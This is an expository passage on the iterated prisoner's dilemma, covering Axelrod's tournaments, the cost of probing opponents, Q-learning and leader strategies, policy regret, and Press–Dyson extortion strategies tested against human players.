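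Three of the other victims were versions of DOWNING with the more optimistic starting guess, including one by eleven-year-old Steve Newman. TESTER cooperated slightly more than half the time after they cooperated. They assumed that *d* was 0, which makes constant cooperation better than alternation whenever *c* is above one half, so they kept cooperating. These programs were supposed to detect exploitable opponents, but TESTER could exploit them because they never defected and so never tested their assumption about *d*. A single defection would have triggered TESTER's apology.

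TRANQUILIZER, by Craig Feathers, was more patient and came 27th with 406 points. Its rule had three stages:

1. It cooperated for the first dozen or two rounds if the opponent did too, though it was ready to defect against an opponent who defected too often.
2. It then defected once without provocation.
3. If the opponent kept cooperating, it defected more often. As long as it was averaging at least 2.25 points a round, it never defected twice in succession or in more than a quarter of the rounds.

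Suppose TRANQUILIZER first defects in round 20. An unconditional cooperator does not respond, so the defections become more frequent until they reach one round in four. At that rate, TRANQUILIZER earns 3.5 points a round and the cooperator 2.25. Tit-for-tat retaliates in round 21, while TRANQUILIZER cooperates, and both cooperate again in round 22. Each player earns 5 points over rounds 20 and 21, instead of the 6 from mutual cooperation. Tit-for-tat averaged 446 points a game against TRANQUILIZER, 7 fewer than full cooperation would have earned, which equals the loss from about seven of these exchanges.

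### What the tests earned and what they cost

Axelrod thinks some contestants learned from the first tournament to be nice and forgiving, while others learned to exploit those who were. The exploiters lowered the forgiving programs' scores, but they also provoked enough punishment to lower their own. Tit-for-two-tats, which would have won the first tournament, came only 24th in the second.

TESTER gained less from the programs it could exploit than it lost against others. It earned 150 points more than mutual cooperation would have given it against each of the five programs that never punished it. But it earned fewer than 300 points against fourteen others, more than 150 points below mutual cooperation each time. Tit-for-tat scored below 300 against only two opponents. Against FRIEDMAN, which entered again, TESTER lost more than 250 points by defecting on the first move, because grim trigger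 responds to a single defection by defecting for the rest of the game, even if the other player returns to cooperation.

Axelrod also argues that contestants underestimated echo effects, in which one player punishes a defection, the other punishes the punishment, and so on. JOSS, an entry in the first tournament, played tit-for-tat but defected 10 percent of the time after the opponent cooperated. In a game against tit-for-tat, its first unprovoked defection, in round 6, led the two programs to take turns defecting. Another in round 25 led both to defect for the rest of the game. JOSS won by 241 points to 236, but each program could have scored 600. A contestant who counted only the 5 points for defecting and the punishment immediately afterward would have missed most of the loss.

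Axelrod judged that no entry managed to "exploit the exploitable without paying too high a cost with the others". Paul Harrington's program came closest. It finished eighth and was the only program in the top fifteen that wasn't nice. It defected in round 37 and with increasing probability afterwards, but stopped its random defections if the opponent retaliated immediately.

Axelrod then simulated future tournaments in which each program became more or less common according to its score. Harrington's program spread for about 200 generations, but by then the programs it exploited were disappearing, and it was extinct by generation 1,000. Exploiters therefore had a second disadvantage, because they depended on programs that scored badly and died out.

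### How much depended on the entries

Axelrod checked whether a different mix of programs would have changed the outcome. Programs' scores against five representative entries accounted for 96 percent of the variation in their overall scores. He then constructed six hypothetical tournaments. In five of them, he made the influence of a different representative five times as large, and in the sixth he did the same for the variation that the representatives didn't explain. Tit-for-tat won five of the six. Robert Leyland's program, which began by cooperating and then tested how much it could get away with, won the other. It had come 49th in the real tournament, but it scored 90 points more than tit-for-tat against the representative whose influence Axelrod had increased in the one it won.

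This is good evidence that tit-for-tat's success was robust to changes in the proportions of the programs Axelrod received, but weaker evidence about populations that contain many unconditional cooperators. The first tournament contained none. DOWNING would have scored 1,000 points against an unconditional cooperator, and its highest score against any program was 604. Axelrod had mostly recruited people who had published on game theory, and most of them knew that tit-for-tat had done well in a preliminary tournament, so they had little reason to submit a program that never retaliated.

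The published scores allow a rough calculation of how many unconditional cooperators it would have taken to change the ranking. Each one would have given DOWNING 400 points more than tit-for-tat. Five of them, added to the original fifteen opponents, would have raised DOWNING's average to 543 and tit-for-tat's to 528. TESTER would have needed nineteen in addition to its 63 opponents, because it defects against such a player only half the time. In both cases, unconditional cooperators would have had to make up about a quarter of the field before the exploiter overtook tit-for-tat. The prober-retaliator needed only 7 percent because its probes cost so little against retaliators. (When a probe pays in general is a calculation for the next section.)

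Larger tournaments have since weakened the case for tit-for-tat as the best all-round strategy. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) returned to the original contest in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* and asked how far its conclusions generalise. Their summary, *A new preprint* (2025), describes a much larger tournament with every strategy available to them. Tit-for-tat did not win, and the best program from Axelrod's second tournament came 16th. Machine training had produced almost all the strategies that finished ahead of it.

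### Win-stay, lose-shift and accidental exploitation

A player can also find exploitable opponents without trying to. In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat*, Nowak and Sigmund (1993) simulated evolving populations of strategies that chose their moves partly at random, with new strategies arising by mutation. They report that win-stay, lose-shift, which they call Pavlov, was unexpectedly successful.

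Win-stay, lose-shift has no opponent model and no planned probes. But suppose a player using it defects by mistake in round 3. The table lists the player's move first and the partner's second.

| Partner | Round 1 | 2 | 3 (mistake) | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | C/C | C/C | D/C | D/C | D/C | D/C | D/C | D/C |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C/C | C/C | D/C | D/D | C/C | C/C | C/C | C/C |
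| Tit-for-tat | C/C | C/C | D/C | D/D | C/D | D/C | D/D | C/D |

The mistaken defection earns 5 points, so the player repeats it. Against an unconditional cooperator, the exploitation continues at 5 points a round until either player makes another mistake. If the partner also follows win-stay, lose-shift, it gets 0 in round 3 and switches to defection. Both players then get 1 point in round 4, and both return to cooperation. The mistake thus reveals whether the partner retaliates, as a deliberate probe would, even though neither player is trying to learn anything.

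This difference stops unconditional cooperators from spreading. Suppose all players make rare mistakes at the same rate. Against an unconditional cooperator, a mistake by either side switches the win-stay, lose-shift player from cooperation to exploitation or back again. Over a long game, that player exploits the cooperator about half the time and averages 4 points a round to the cooperator's 1.5. Two win-stay, lose-shift players recover from mistakes so quickly that they average almost 3. An unconditional cooperator who appears in a population of them therefore earns about half as much as they do.

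Mistakes allow unconditional cooperators to spread among tit-for-tat players. One mistake sets two tit-for-tat players alternating defections, and another can either restore cooperation or lock them into mutual defection. Over a long game they average only 2.25 points a round. An unconditional cooperator averages close to 3 against tit-for-tat because it never answers a defection with another. Once unconditional cooperators have spread, constant defectors have many players to exploit. Tit-for-tat still won when Axelrod reran his first tournament with a 1 percent chance that a player would misperceive the other's last move, but the entries in that tournament were fixed, so unconditional cooperators could not multiply.

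Win-stay, lose-shift is nevertheless poor at telling retaliators apart. After one mistake against tit-for-tat, it falls into the three-round cycle in the table and averages 2 points a round. Against grim trigger, it alternates between 1 and 0 points indefinitely. It is also vulnerable to constant defectors. Frozen Evolution, a website on evolutionary biology, describes it as fairly successful but not evolutionarily stable.

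## Learning an opponent's type, and what a test costs

Programs such as TESTER lost points by testing their opponents, and whether the tests were worth those points depended on the other entrants. The payoffs make it possible to calculate the loss in advance, and how common exploitable opponents must be for testing to be worthwhile. An agent also needs a way to learn how its opponents behave, and every method tried so far has trouble with a grim trigger player.

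### What mutual cooperation hides

An opponent's first cooperative move rules out an unconditional defector. Further rounds of mutual cooperation can't show whether the opponent is an unconditional cooperator, a tit-for-tat player or a grim trigger player, because these three types differ only in how they respond to a defection.

Bayes' rule specifies exactly what an agent can learn from its opponent's moves. The agent starts with a probability for each type on its list. For example, it might believe that 20 percent of opponents are unconditional cooperators, 70 percent play tit-for-tat and 10 percent play grim trigger. After each round, it multiplies each probability by the chance that this type would have made the move it just saw, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

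| Agent's moves | Opponent's moves | Unconditional cooperator | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | None yet | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| C in 100 rounds | C in 100 rounds | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| D | C | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| D, C | C, C | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| D, C | C, D | 0% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| D, C, C | C, D, C | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| D, C, C | C, D, D | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The players move simultaneously, so the agent sees the response to its defection only in the next round. Telling tit-for-tat from grim trigger takes another round, because the agent has to cooperate in round 2 to see whether the opponent goes back to cooperating in round 3.

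The agent also has to decide how to act on its belief. At δ = 0.9 and the starting odds above, always cooperating earns 30 points on average, alternating between defection and cooperation earns 27.5, and always defecting earns 21.2. An agent that compares only these fixed plans will cooperate, so its belief will never change. Given these odds, the program in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments that plays the best response to the most likely type would cooperate with everybody and never discover that a fifth of its opponents were harmless. Defecting once and then choosing later moves based on the reply earns 31.4 points, and the extra 1.4 points come entirely from what the agent learns.

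Replies are less conclusive in practice because opponents make mistakes. Suppose every opponent does the opposite of what its rule requires in 5 percent of rounds. If the opponent cooperates after the probe, the probability that it is an unconditional cooperator rises from 20 to 83 percent, but there is still a 15 percent chance that it plays tit-for-tat and failed to retaliate by mistake. An agent that starts exploiting such an opponent therefore has to keep watching for retaliation in later rounds.

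### The price of a probe

An agent can test its opponent by defecting in round 1 and cooperating in round 2. If the opponent cooperates in round 2, the agent defects from round 3 onwards. If the opponent defects in round 2, the agent keeps cooperating unless the opponent defects again in round 3. The agent's payoffs at δ = 0.9 are as follows.

| Opponent | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Each later round | Expected total | Compared with never probing |
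|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 48.2 | +18.2 |
| Tit-for-tat | 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 29.3 | −0.7 |
| Grim trigger | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 12.3 | −17.7 |

Cooperating in round 2 loses the agent 1.8 points against an unconditional cooperator, which it could have exploited straight away, but gains it 1.5 points against tit-for-tat by ending the retaliation a round earlier. If those are the only two types, cooperating in round 2 is worthwhile unless unconditional cooperators make up more than about 46 percent of opponents.

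Probing loses few points against tit-for-tat. If a fraction *u* of opponents are unconditional cooperators and the rest play tit-for-tat, then at a continuation probability δ of 0.9 the probe raises the expected score when 18.2*u* is greater than 0.7(1 − *u*), or when *u* exceeds 3.7 percent. In general, the probe gains 2 + 2δ²/(1 − δ) points against an unconditional cooperator and loses 3δ − 2 against tit-for-tat. The break-even share of unconditional cooperators stays below 5 percent at every δ above 2/3 and is about 0.5 percent at δ = 0.99.

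If a probe is worth making at all, the agent should make it in round 1. Waiting teaches the agent nothing and, as with any first defection, only scales down the gain and the loss together.

If a fraction *g* of the population plays grim trigger, a fraction *u* cooperates unconditionally and the rest play tit-for-tat, the probe yields a net gain only when 18.9*u* is greater than 0.7 + 17.0*g*. Roughly one grim player per unconditional cooperator is therefore enough to remove the gain. When unconditional cooperators make up 10, 20 or 30 percent of the population, the gain disappears once grim players reach about 7, 18 or 29 percent, respectively.

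The ratio is close to one because the possible gain and loss per round are equal. Exploiting a cooperator earns 5 points a round instead of 3, while being locked into mutual defection with a grim player earns 1 instead of 3. A longer game increases both amounts together. In Keiffer and Deutsch's experiment, exploitation earned 10 cents a round more than mutual cooperation, but mutual defection earned 20 cents less. With those payoffs and a long game, half as many grim players would have been enough.

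Unforgiving players therefore protect harmless ones who look like them. An unconditional cooperator does nothing to deter a probe, and its total falls from 30 points to 2.7 when it meets this prober. The risk that the opponent is a grim trigger player deters the prober. Tit-for-tat offers the cooperator hardly any such protection. It limits its own loss from a probe to 1.2 points, but its forgiveness lets probers test strangers with little loss to themselves. A grim player loses 14.2 points if it is probed, so its severity benefits it only when probers expect that severity.

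This helps explain why the prober-retaliator needed so few Mice, since none of Maynard Smith and Price's strategies punished a provocation permanently. The protection for harmless opponents also depends on agents being unable to tell them from grim players. If an agent can identify a harmless opponent from a label or from records of its earlier games, it can exploit that opponent without the risk of provoking a grim player.

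The list of types can also be wrong. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a suite of DeepMind tests that pairs trained agents with partners they have never met. In its prisoner's dilemma scenarios, with the usual payoffs, the partners include unconditional cooperators, tit-for-tat players, grim trigger players and "two-strikes" grim players, who defect forever after the second defection against them. A two-strikes player doesn't respond to a single probe, so the agent above would mistake it for an unconditional cooperator. The agent would then earn 19.0 points at δ = 0.9, compared with 30 for cooperating throughout and 32 for defecting once and then cooperating.

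For this reason, Agapiou and colleagues advise against testing. They recommend starting with cooperation and retaliating only if the partner defects, even though constant defection would be the best reply to some of the partners. In the eight-player version, players collect coloured resources that commit them to cooperating or defecting. They can infer from a shortage of the cooperative resource that the others are cooperating, but not which of them would retaliate.

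### Learning without a list of types

Q-learning doesn't need a list. A Q-learner keeps a table of estimates of the total payoff from each move in each situation it can distinguish. After every round, it shifts the relevant estimate part of the way towards the payoff it just received plus the discounted estimate for the best next move. It usually chooses the move with the higher estimate, but sometimes chooses at random in case the other move is better than estimated.

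Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tried a range of Q-learners against tit-for-tat, and every one learned to play optimally. They varied how many past rounds the learners could see, whether the learners used lookup tables or recurrent neural networks, and how long they explored. For a learner that remembers its own last move, the correct table at δ = 0.9 is small:

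| Situation | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat is about to cooperate | 30 | 29.3 |
| Tit-for-tat is about to defect | 27 | 25.3 |

Probing tit-for-tat loses the learner 0.7 points, the difference between the values in the top row. The learner has to estimate totals of about 30 points accurately enough to detect this difference, while the immediate payoffs favor the probe, 5 points to 3.

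An agent that learns to cooperate with one tit-for-tat player has found a good response to that partner without representing it as a type, so this doesn't show that the agent can tell tit-for-tat players from unconditional cooperators. A more recent study, *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies*, gives learners a more varied population, with 49 Q-learners and 49 "mentors" that follow fixed strategies.

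Sandholm and Crites found that a Q-learner had more difficulty against another Q-learner than against tit-for-tat because the other learner's behaviour kept changing. Longer histories, lookup tables and longer exploration all helped. Two Q-learners can still learn to cooperate. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque et al., 2023) identifies conditions under which they learn win-stay, lose-shift.

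### Leaders and followers

Littman and Stone (2001), in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, call a Q-learner a follower because it looks for the best response to its opponent and ignores its own influence on what the opponent does. They asked how a player could exploit this. Their motivating example was the US radio spectrum auctions, where the law barred bidders from negotiating openly, but bidders could threaten to raise a rival's prices in one market if the rival competed with them in another.

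They tested two leader strategies. Bully, the third strategy of that name in this literature, assumes the opponent will learn the best reply to whatever Bully does, and repeats the move that earns Bully the most given that reply. Godfather looks for a pair of moves that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself alone. It plays its half of the pair and, if the opponent does not play the other half, holds the opponent in the next round to the payoff the opponent could guarantee itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, Bully always defects and Godfather plays tit-for-tat.

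Each leader played 30,000 rounds against a Q-learner, and Littman and Stone averaged the leader's payoff over the last 5,000. They ran each experiment 100 times. They used two kinds of Q-learner, one with no memory and one that remembered its own last move. The leaders also played chicken, in which mutual cooperation pays each player 3 and mutual defection pays each 1. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3.5 and the cooperator gets 1.5.

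| Game | Learner | Bully's points per round | Godfather's points per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | No memory | 1.20 | 1.38 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Remembers its last move | 1.20 | 2.95 |
| Chicken | No memory | 3.38 | 2.85 |
| Chicken | Remembers its last move | 3.37 | 2.95 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, Godfather's threat worked reliably only on the learner with a memory. A learner without memory can't connect a punishment to the defection that caused it. It attributes the 5 points to defecting, and if it then cooperates and gets 0, it attributes the 0 to cooperating. Remembering one move is enough to correct this mistake.

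The results from chicken show that a learner can be exploited precisely because it correctly learns the best response to an opponent who won't yield. Against a player who always defects, cooperating earns 1.5 and defecting earns 1, so the learner cooperates. Bully then earns 3.5 points in nearly every round, while the learner earns about 1.5. Bully gains little in the prisoner's dilemma because the learner's best response to constant defection is to defect as well.

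### Models, and mistakes that can't be undone

David Carmel and Shaul Markovitch's *Learning Models of Intelligent Agents* (1996) describes an agent that models its opponent as a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of internal states. Each state specifies a move, and the other player's move determines the next state. The agent infers the automaton from the opponent's past behaviour and then calculates the best strategy against it.

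The three cooperative types are automata with at most two states. An unconditional cooperator has one state. Tit-for-tat has a cooperative state and a punishing state, and the other player's moves switch it between them. Grim trigger has the same two states but never leaves the punishing state once it enters.

A learner that prefers simple models can mistake a retaliatory opponent for an exploitable one. The smallest automaton that fits a history of mutual cooperation has a single state, in which it always cooperates. If the learner accepts this model, it will treat every cooperative stranger as exploitable and start defecting. If the opponent plays tit-for-tat, the learner can correct the model after one reply and restore cooperation. It can also correct the model against grim trigger, but it can't restore cooperation in that game because grim trigger defects forever after a single defection.

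Random exploration has the same problem. Littman and Stone's Q-learners chose at random in 10 percent of rounds, so even after deciding to cooperate they would defect in about 5 percent of them. At that rate, the chance of playing 100 rounds with a grim player without provoking it is about 0.6 percent. An agent that explores this way tests its opponent without considering the consequences, and continues long after the results are useful.

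Exploration is still useful when mistakes are reversible. In *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems* (1997), Carmel and Markovitch report that their model-based learner outperformed non-adaptive agents and reinforcement learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and that exploration significantly improved its results.

In *How to explore your opponent's strategy (almost) optimally*, Carmel and Markovitch (1998) next replaced their single model of the opponent with a probability distribution over several, so that the agent could weigh the possible losses from exploring. The agent evaluates each move by what it is likely to earn in the long run and by what it would reveal about the opponent. The calculation that gave 31.4 points for a probe is a small example of this method, because it works out the consequences of each possible reply before the agent makes its first move. Giving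 grim trigger even a modest probability lowers the expected value of defecting, so the agent can recognise the danger before it acts. Carmel and Markovitch report that this method did better than other exploration methods in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It still depends on having the right models in the distribution, and an agent that gives grim trigger no weight will probe as freely as before.

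Tournament players have since used the same approach. *Exploiting Evolutionary Modeling to Prevail in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Tournaments* (Gaudesi, Piccolo and colleagues, 2016) reviews work from the 2000s on players that classify an opponent's behaviour and choose a counter-strategy. It also introduces a new player of this kind.

### Regret against an opponent who reacts

Online learning researchers usually judge an algorithm by its regret, which is how much more the best fixed move would have earned than the algorithm did. The usual definition holds the opponent's moves constant. Arora, Dekel and Tewari argue in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) that this makes little sense if different play would have changed the opponent's moves.

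An agent that always defects against tit-for-tat for 100 rounds earns 104 points. Tit-for-tat cooperates once and then defects 99 times, and constant cooperation against that fixed sequence of moves would earn only 3 points. The agent therefore has no regret by the usual definition. But if it had cooperated throughout, tit-for-tat would have done the same, and the agent would have earned 300 points.

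Arora and colleagues propose measuring policy regret instead, which compares the agent's total with what a fixed move would have earned if the agent had played it from the start and the opponent had reacted accordingly. Let *r*ₜ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₜ) be the agent's payoff in round *t* after it has made the moves *x*₁ to *x*ₜ. The opponent's rule is built into this function. The two measures, written here for points gained where they use losses, are:

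- Ordinary regret is the largest value, over fixed moves *y*, of the sum over all rounds of *r*ₜ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁, *y*) − *r*ₜ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₜ).
- Policy regret is the largest value, over fixed moves *y*, of the sum over all rounds of *r*ₜ(*y*, …, *y*) − *r*ₜ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₜ).

The measures agree about an unconditional cooperator, whose moves do not depend on the agent's. They give opposite verdicts on tit-for-tat.

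| Opponent, over 100 rounds | Agent's play | Points | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | Always cooperate | 300 | 200 | 200 |
| Unconditional cooperator | Always defect | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | Always cooperate | 300 | 200 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | Always defect | 104 | 0 | 196 |

Ordinary regret is the same in the third row as in the first, and in the fourth as in the second, so it scores play against a retaliator as if the retaliator were harmless. An algorithm can minimise ordinary regret by provoking the opponent until every alternative would have done badly too, which Arora and colleagues describe as learning to make "its competitors look bad". *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) asks whether a player with no policy regret must also have no ordinary regret, and the third row is a counterexample.

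This version of policy regret compares the agent only with players who make the same move in every round. Against a partner who forgives 40 percent of defections, alternating between defection and cooperation averages 3.1 points a round in a long game, while constant cooperation earns 3 and constant defection 2.6. An agent that always cooperated would therefore have no policy regret, even though alternating would have earned it more.

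To do better on the new measure, Arora and colleagues make an ordinary learning algorithm repeat each chosen move for a whole block of rounds and give it only the block's average payoff. With blocks of ten rounds against tit-for-tat, a block of cooperation averages 3 points a round, or 2.7 if it follows a block of defection. A block of defection averages 1 point, or 1.4 if it follows a block of cooperation. Most of the delayed punishment now falls within the block that caused it, so the algorithm can learn to cooperate. Against an unconditional cooperator, cooperation averages 3 points and defection averages 5, so the same algorithm learns to defect.

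They prove that this works against any opponent that reacts only to a limited number of the agent's recent moves. The agent doesn't need to know that number, though the guarantee is weaker when the opponent's memory is longer. When the agent chooses from a fixed set of moves, total policy regret grows no faster than the number of rounds raised to the power 2/3, so the guaranteed limit on the average shortfall per round halves when the game is eight times as long.

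Grim trigger doesn't qualify, because its response to one defection lasts for the rest of the game. Arora and colleagues prove that, for every learning algorithm, some opponent with unlimited memory causes policy regret that grows in proportion to the length of the game. For any first move the algorithm might make, they construct an opponent that punishes that move in every later round, whatever the algorithm does next. The algorithm may make that move before it has any information about the opponent, and its ordinary regret against this opponent is still zero.

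The same difficulty arises in the prisoner's dilemma with just two possible opponents, an unconditional cooperator and a grim trigger player. Suppose an agent plays one of them for *T* rounds and first defects in round *N*. Both opponents behave identically until then, so the agent can't choose a different *N* for each.

1. Against the unconditional cooperator, the agent earned 3 points instead of 5 in each of the first *N* − 1 rounds. It therefore falls at least 2(*N* − 1) points short of constant defection.
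2. Against the grim player, it earns 3 points in each of those rounds, 5 in round *N* and at most 1 in each round afterwards. It therefore falls at least 2(*T* − *N*) − 2 points short of constant cooperation.
3. The two shortfalls add up to at least 2*T* − 4, whatever the value of *N*. If the agent never defects, it loses nothing against the grim player but falls 2*T* points short against the unconditional cooperator.

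Every learner therefore falls short by at least *T* − 2 points on average, or about one point a round, against one of the two opponents. More computing power or a better model can't reduce this loss, because the agent lacks the information it needs until it defects. An agent that tosses a coin before round 1 to decide whether to always cooperate or always defect comes within two points of the best possible guarantee.

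The earlier calculation avoided this result by assuming that the agent knew how common each type was. Without that knowledge, a designer has to decide which opponents matter most. Powers and Shoham's *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* makes this choice part of its standard for a good algorithm. It requires the algorithm to approach the best possible payoff only against a class of opponents the designer specifies, and accepts a weaker guarantee against everybody else. No algorithm can meet that standard if the class contains both the unconditional cooperator and grim trigger.

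## Extortion strategies and how people answered them

An opponent can choose its rule based on how a learner will respond. Littman and Stone's leaders did this, though their Bully gained little from it in the prisoner's dilemma. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) presents rules that do much better. A player using one of them gives the learner just enough to keep it cooperating and takes most of the benefit.

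### Fixing the relation between two scores

The rules are memory-one strategies, which depend only on the previous round. Four probabilities describe each one: the chance that the player cooperates after both players cooperated, after only it cooperated, after only it defected, and after both defected. Tit-for-tat is (1, 0, 1, 0); win-stay, lose-shift is (1, 0, 0, 1); and grim trigger is (1, 0, 0, 0). Scores in this section are average points per round in a very long game, where δ is close to 1.

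Each probability implies a change in how much the player cooperates. After mutual cooperation, a player who has just cooperated does so again with probability *p*₁, a change of *p*₁ − 1. For the other three outcomes the changes are *p*₂ − 1, *p*₃ and *p*₄. Over a long game the changes must average zero, because the share of rounds in which a player cooperates can't keep rising or falling. Now suppose the player picks its probabilities so that, in all four outcomes,

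change = α × own payoff + β × partner's payoff + γ

for some fixed numbers α, β and γ. The right-hand side must then average zero as well, so the two scores satisfy α*s*₁ + β*s*₂ + γ = 0 whatever the partner does. Press and Dyson proved this by showing that a certain determinant vanishes, and called the rules zero-determinant strategies.

Tit-for-tat is one of them. Its changes are 0, −1, 1 and 0, one-fifth of the difference between the two players' payoffs, so it forces equal scores. Another is (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2), which holds the partner's score at 2 points whatever the partner does. A player can fix its partner's score anywhere between 1 and 3 in this way, but it can't fix its own.

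An extortioner tries to make its gain over the mutual-defection payoff a fixed multiple, called the extortion factor, of its partner's gain. If mutual defection gives each player 1 point and the factor is 3, the extortioner aims to exceed 1 point by three times as much as its partner does. The table shows how to derive Press and Dyson's example. Dividing the third column by 26 keeps every probability between 0 and 1.

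| Last round (extortioner, partner) | Payoffs | (Own − 1) − 3 × (partner's − 1) | Change | Chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 3, 3 | −4 | −4/26 | 11/13 |
| C, D | 0, 5 | −13 | −13/26 | 1/2 |
| D, C | 5, 0 | 7 | 7/26 | 7/26 |
| D, D | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This strategy defects after 2 in 13 rounds of mutual cooperation and never cooperates after a round of mutual defection. It still looks harmless because it usually repays cooperation with cooperation and sometimes forgives a defection.

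| Partner's play | Extortioner's score | Partner's score |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cooperates at random in 25% of rounds | 1.83 | 1.28 |
| Cooperates at random in 50% of rounds | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Cooperates at random in 75% of rounds | 3.20 | 1.73 |
| Always cooperates | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.36 | 1.45 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A partner who only wants to raise its own score does better each time it cooperates more, so it eventually cooperates in every round. It then averages 1.91 points per round, while the extortioner defects in 4 rounds out of 11 and averages 3.73. Both scores peak together because the extortioner's surplus is always three times the partner's.

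The partner will also stop always defecting on its own, because cooperating once gains it about 1.15 points on average. It loses 1 point in the round when it cooperates. The extortioner then cooperates with probability 7/26 and, while the partner goes back to defecting, repeats each cooperative move with probability 1/2. The extortioner therefore makes an average of 7/13 cooperative moves, each worth 4 extra points to the partner.

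In simulations with an extortion factor of 5, all ten versions of the learner reached full cooperation, where the learner scored 1.59 points and the extortioner 3.94. Press and Dyson did not prove that every path of small improvements leads to full cooperation. A larger factor raises the extortioner's best score towards 4.33 but lowers the partner's towards 1, which leaves the partner no reason to cooperate.

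### Exploitable without being harmless

The partner here is a naive learner, which adjusts its play to raise its own payoff and ignores that others anticipate its adjustments. Constant defection earns 5 points a round against an unconditional cooperator but only about 1 against a naive learner that has had time to respond. Extortion at a factor of 3 earns 3.73 against either. The learner's responsiveness protects it from crude exploitation, but an extortioner uses that responsiveness to get it to cooperate.

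The learner won't give up even one point to punish the other player by taking away three. It does stop cooperating with a constant defector, but only because this raises its own score. The extortioner therefore only has to ensure that the learner scores slightly less by withdrawing cooperation than by complying. Optimising more skilfully doesn't help the learner, since full cooperation is the best response to a fixed extortioner. A longer memory doesn't help either, because the relation between the two scores holds whatever moves the learner makes. Meulemans and colleagues report in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) that some learning algorithms have found similar strategies by training against naive learners.

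Press and Dyson think only a partner with a "theory of mind" can do better, one that recognises that the extortioner has a strategy and could change it. For such a partner the game becomes an ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A partner that accepts an extortion factor of 3 earns 0.91 points a round more than it would from mutual defection. If it refuses, it gives up those points but deprives the extortioner of 2.73, which may persuade the extortioner to ask for less.

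Threatening to refuse works only if the extortioner is paying attention. If it has fixed its strategy and "gone to lunch", in Press and Dyson's phrase, refusal only loses the opponent points. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund point out in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) that two extortioners hold each other to a surplus of zero, so extortion becomes less successful as it spreads.

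### People against extortionate programs

The first experiment to test extortion on people came two years later. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 first-year biology students in Kiel and Hamburg each play 60 rounds against one of four programs. The game used the usual payoffs, with each point worth 10 euro cents. The students didn't know how long the game would last and weren't told whether their opponent was a person or a computer.

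Two programs were extortionate, with factors of 3 and 1.5. The other two were generous zero-determinant strategies, which use the score from mutual cooperation as their baseline instead of the score from mutual defection. When cooperation falls short, the strong generous program loses 3 times as much as its partner, and the mild one loses 1.5 times as much.

| Program | People | After C, C | After C, D | After D, C | After D, D | Program's earnings per round |
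|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 16 | 0.692 | 0 | 0.538 | 0 | 19.2 cents |
| Mild extortion | 14 | 0.857 | 0 | 0.786 | 0 | 20.8 cents |
| Mild generosity | 14 | 1 | 0.077 | 1 | 0.154 | 23.5 cents |
| Strong generosity | 16 | 1 | 0.182 | 1 | 0.364 | 23.7 cents |

(The middle columns give the program's chance of cooperating, with its own last move first.)

A person earned the most against all four programs by cooperating in every round. The extortioners earned more than their human partners, as the theory guarantees, but less than the generous programs. People cooperated in 34.2 percent of rounds with the extortioners and 67.7 percent with the generous programs. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people facing extortioners never cooperated, compared with one person in 30 facing generous programs.

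People facing strong extortion lost money by refusing to cooperate fully. Excluding the €10 attendance fee, they earned about 12.8 cents a round and would have earned about 19 by cooperating fully. People facing strong generosity earned about 28. Hilbe and colleagues estimate that cooperating 10 percent less with the strong extortioner cost a person 1.1 cents a round and the program 2.9. They interpret this as costly punishment, with a ratio between the two losses close to those in experiments that let people pay to fine each other.

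It is harder to tell whether people meant to punish the extortioners by cooperating less with them. People cooperated 81.1 percent of the time after the program had cooperated and 22.0 percent after it had defected. In a long game, someone who mechanically followed those two averages would cooperate in about 37 percent of rounds with the extortioners and 63 percent with the generous programs. An ordinary habit of reciprocity therefore accounts for most of the gap, and a person could have that habit without noticing any scheme. Tit-for-tat, which has no theory of mind, also brings an extortioner down to 1 point.

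But a fixed habit doesn't explain why behaviour changed during the game. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, reanalysed the two strong treatments. Cooperation began at about 31 percent in both, and by the last three rounds it had reached 85.4 percent against the generous program but only 33.3 percent against the extortionate one. In their simulations, a learner whose only objective was its own payoff came to cooperate with both programs, whereas one whose objectives also included equal and efficient outcomes withheld cooperation from the extortionate program. More than half of the participants had told Hilbe and colleagues that a concern for equality influenced their choices.

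### When people know they face a program

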